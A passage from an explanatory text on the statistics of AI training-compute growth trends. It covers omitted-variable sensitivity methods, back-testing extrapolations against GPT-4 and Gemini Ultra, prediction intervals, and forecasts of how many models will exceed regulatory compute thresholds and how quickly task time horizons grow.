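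A missing factor that explains less than 13% of both the variation in dates and the remaining variation in compute could not have this effect, but one that explains little of one and much of the other could. In the invented example of academic and industrial systems, the type of organisation explained only 8% of the variation in dates but, with a scatter of 0.5 OOM, 79% of the remaining variation in compute. A missing factor with the same two shares would lower the estimate from 4.7x to 3.4x. Comparing a missing factor with a known one in this way is usually easier than judging a percentage in the abstract.

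Emily Oster's method, published in 2019, estimates the effect of the missing factors from what happened when the analyst added the measured ones. A common approximation is

adjusted slope = long slope − (short slope − long slope) × (R²_max − R²_long) / (R²_long − R²_short)

The adjustment for unmeasured factors assumes that they are related to release date as strongly as the measured ones are. R²_max is the highest R² that any regression could reach. It should be below 1 here, because no regression can explain the errors in the compute estimates. As an invented example, suppose that adding domain and country to the 428-model regression raised R² from 0.60 to 0.75 and lowered the slope from 0.67 to 0.62. With an R²_max of 0.9, the adjusted slope would be 0.62 − 0.05 × 0.15/0.15 = 0.57, or 3.7x per year.

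The assumption of equal strength is the weak point. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) reports that earlier methods of this kind can give wrong answers about robustness when the measured factors are correlated with the missing ones, as domain, country and budget probably are. These methods can also mislead when used for differences between groups. Under them, a missing factor may need to be very strong to bring a difference to exactly zero, yet a much weaker one can sometimes reverse its sign.

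Neither method shows whether the missing factor exists. The guide to *sensemakr*, Cinelli and Hazlett's software, stresses that researchers still have to argue from knowledge of the subject whether a factor of that strength is plausible. For a compute trend, researchers also have to argue that the factor belongs in the regression.

### Testing a trend by prediction

Predicting the compute of systems that were not in the data avoids much of this argument. Using only data from before June 2020, Epoch AI found growth rates of 3.2x per year for notable models (90% interval 2.7x to 3.8x) and 6.9x for frontier models (5.9x to 8.0x). The table shows extrapolations from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP at those two rates and at the recommended 4x and 5x.

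| Assumed growth per year | GPT-4, March 2023 | Prediction / estimate | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | Prediction / estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x | 8e24 | 0.4 | 1.8e25 | 0.4 |
| 4x | 1.5e25 | 0.7 | 4e25 | 0.8 |
| 5x | 2.7e25 | 1.3 | 8e25 | 1.7 |
| 6.9x | 7e25 | 3.2 | 2.6e26 | 5.2 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of actual compute | 2.1e25 | | 5e25 | |

Rates of 4x and 5x come within a factor of two both times, but so does every rate from 3.6x to 5.3x, so the two matches barely narrow the range. They are also not independent, since both start from GPT-3 and an error in its figure would shift both ratios together. GPT-4's compute is uncertain too. If its "Speculative" estimate is off by a factor of 31, true growth between GPT-3 and GPT-4 could have been as low as 1.3x or as high as 16x per year.

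Epoch AI also chose 4x and 5x with hindsight, and the two rates that an analyst could have found in 2020 matched later growth less well. Compute grew about 4.6x per year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 4.3x per year from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra. Both figures fall outside the 90% intervals for both 2020 rates.

A stronger test repeats the exercise from many starting dates and checks the predictions against every later system, not only the record-holders. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) does part of this by predicting how many models would pass four high compute thresholds in 2024. Extrapolations from data up to 2022 were off by 5 models on average, and those from data up to 2019 were off by 8.5.

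### An interval for the next system

The 2020 intervals were too narrow for the test partly because they describe the slope, not individual systems. For a date t₀, the standard error of the fitted line's height is

σ × √( 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² )

The standard error for predicting one new system is

σ × √( 1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² )

The extra 1 stands for the new system's own distance from the line. It does not shrink as the sample grows.

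The 333 notable models in the 2024 analysis have a scatter of 1.8 OOM around the trend line. Seven years after their average release date, the 90% interval extends a factor of about 2.4 each way for the line and about 1,000 each way for a single new system. Ten times as much data would cut the 2.4 to 1.3 but leave the 1,000 almost unchanged. For top-10 models, which have a scatter of 0.73 OOM, the interval for the next system extends a factor of about 16 each way. These figures ignore the longer tail below the line, so both the upper and lower limits are probably too high.

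A few individual models give only a rough estimate of a growth rate. If GPT-3 and Gemini Ultra scatter around the trend as much as other top-10 models, the growth rate measured between them has a standard error of 0.73 × √2 / 3.5 = 0.29 OOM per year. That is three times the difference between 4x and 5x annual growth.

### What the difference does to a forecast

Growth of 5x per year instead of 4x makes compute 1.25 times as large after one year, 2.4 times after four and 9.3 times after ten. The four-year difference is well within the variation in compute between individual models, but it is large when forecasting how many chips or power stations all the largest runs together will need.

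Regulators who use compute thresholds face a version of this question. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval, median 165) and that 45 to 148 will exceed 1e26 FLOP (median 81). They projected the total compute available for AI and assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

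Their growth rate for total compute, 4.1x per year, is a compromise. Training compute in the data had grown 6.3x per year, and a separate forecast of chip supply gave 3.4x. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, and they describe that choice as subjective. They also published results for other weights, which show how much depends on it:

| Weight on the 6.3x trend | Growth per year | Median above 1e25 FLOP | Median above 1e26 FLOP | Median above 1e27 FLOP |
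|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7x | 150 | 64 | 15 |
| 25% (main forecast) | 4.1x | 165 | 81 | 27 |
| 50% | 4.9x | 195 | 101 | 41 |

Raising the growth rate from 3.7x to 4.9x increases the number of models above the lowest threshold by 30% and the number above the highest by a factor of 2.7. The growth rate matters most for thresholds near the frontier, while the number of smaller models matters more for thresholds far below it. When Kumar and Manning gave smaller models a much larger share of training compute, the median number of models above 1e25 FLOP rose from 165 to 359, a larger increase than any growth rate they tried would produce. The growth rate hardly matters for a threshold that moves with the frontier. They expect 14 to 16 new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run in each year from 2025 to 2028.

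Kumar and Manning checked the method against 2020 to 2023, and all 24 observed counts were inside the 90% intervals. This gives limited support for the method because the model's parameters came from the same years, and in four of the 24 cases both the count and the whole interval were zero. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that they often had only six yearly data points to calibrate an interval.

Epoch AI's forecast from the following month is higher, with a median of 235 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by 2030. It assumes that the largest run grows by 4.6x per year and that the number of notable models with known compute grows by 18% per year. Its low and high scenarios give 61 and 528 models by varying investment, the total number of models and the number near the frontier. Epoch AI found that the result depends more on the total number of models and how compute is distributed among them than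 on investment in the largest run. It also checked the scenarios against the power supply, which a regression on past compute would not do. An early version of the median scenario needed so much electricity in 2030 that Epoch AI cut the cost of the largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion.

Slower compute growth could also delay what AI systems are able to do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* concerns the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a given reliability. It derives the relation

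growth of time horizon = c × growth of research and training compute

where both growth rates are logarithmic and c is constant. If compute growth falls by half, so does the growth of the time horizon. By the same relation, 4x growth per year instead of 5x would delay a milestone four years away by about eight months. The paper applies it to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and reach 80% reliability on them seven years later than the simple trend implies.

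The forecast's most important assumption is that better algorithms come only from experiments, which need compute, so AI systems doing research could not speed up progress without more chips. If research staff also contribute and their number keeps growing as before, halving compute growth slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The forecast also assumes that the relation between compute and time horizon stays a power law, but the paper's data on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families show slight signs of diminishing returns. Accounting for these diminishing returns lengthens the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

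The evidence for proportionality is weak because compute and the time horizon both followed nearly straight lines from 2019 to 2025. The ratio of their slopes can be calculated from such data, but not whether one line would bend if the other did. Newer data fit the relation poorly. The time horizon doubled every seven months in the paper's data, but in November 2026 METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and public models with horizons of up to 27 hours. If c were constant, compute growth would have had to nearly double on the logarithmic scale, for example from 5x to more than 20x per year, and no published estimate for frontier training runs shows an increase close to that. If the faster trend continued, models would complete tasks of one working month with 50% reliability in the second half of 2027, before either of the paper's dates.
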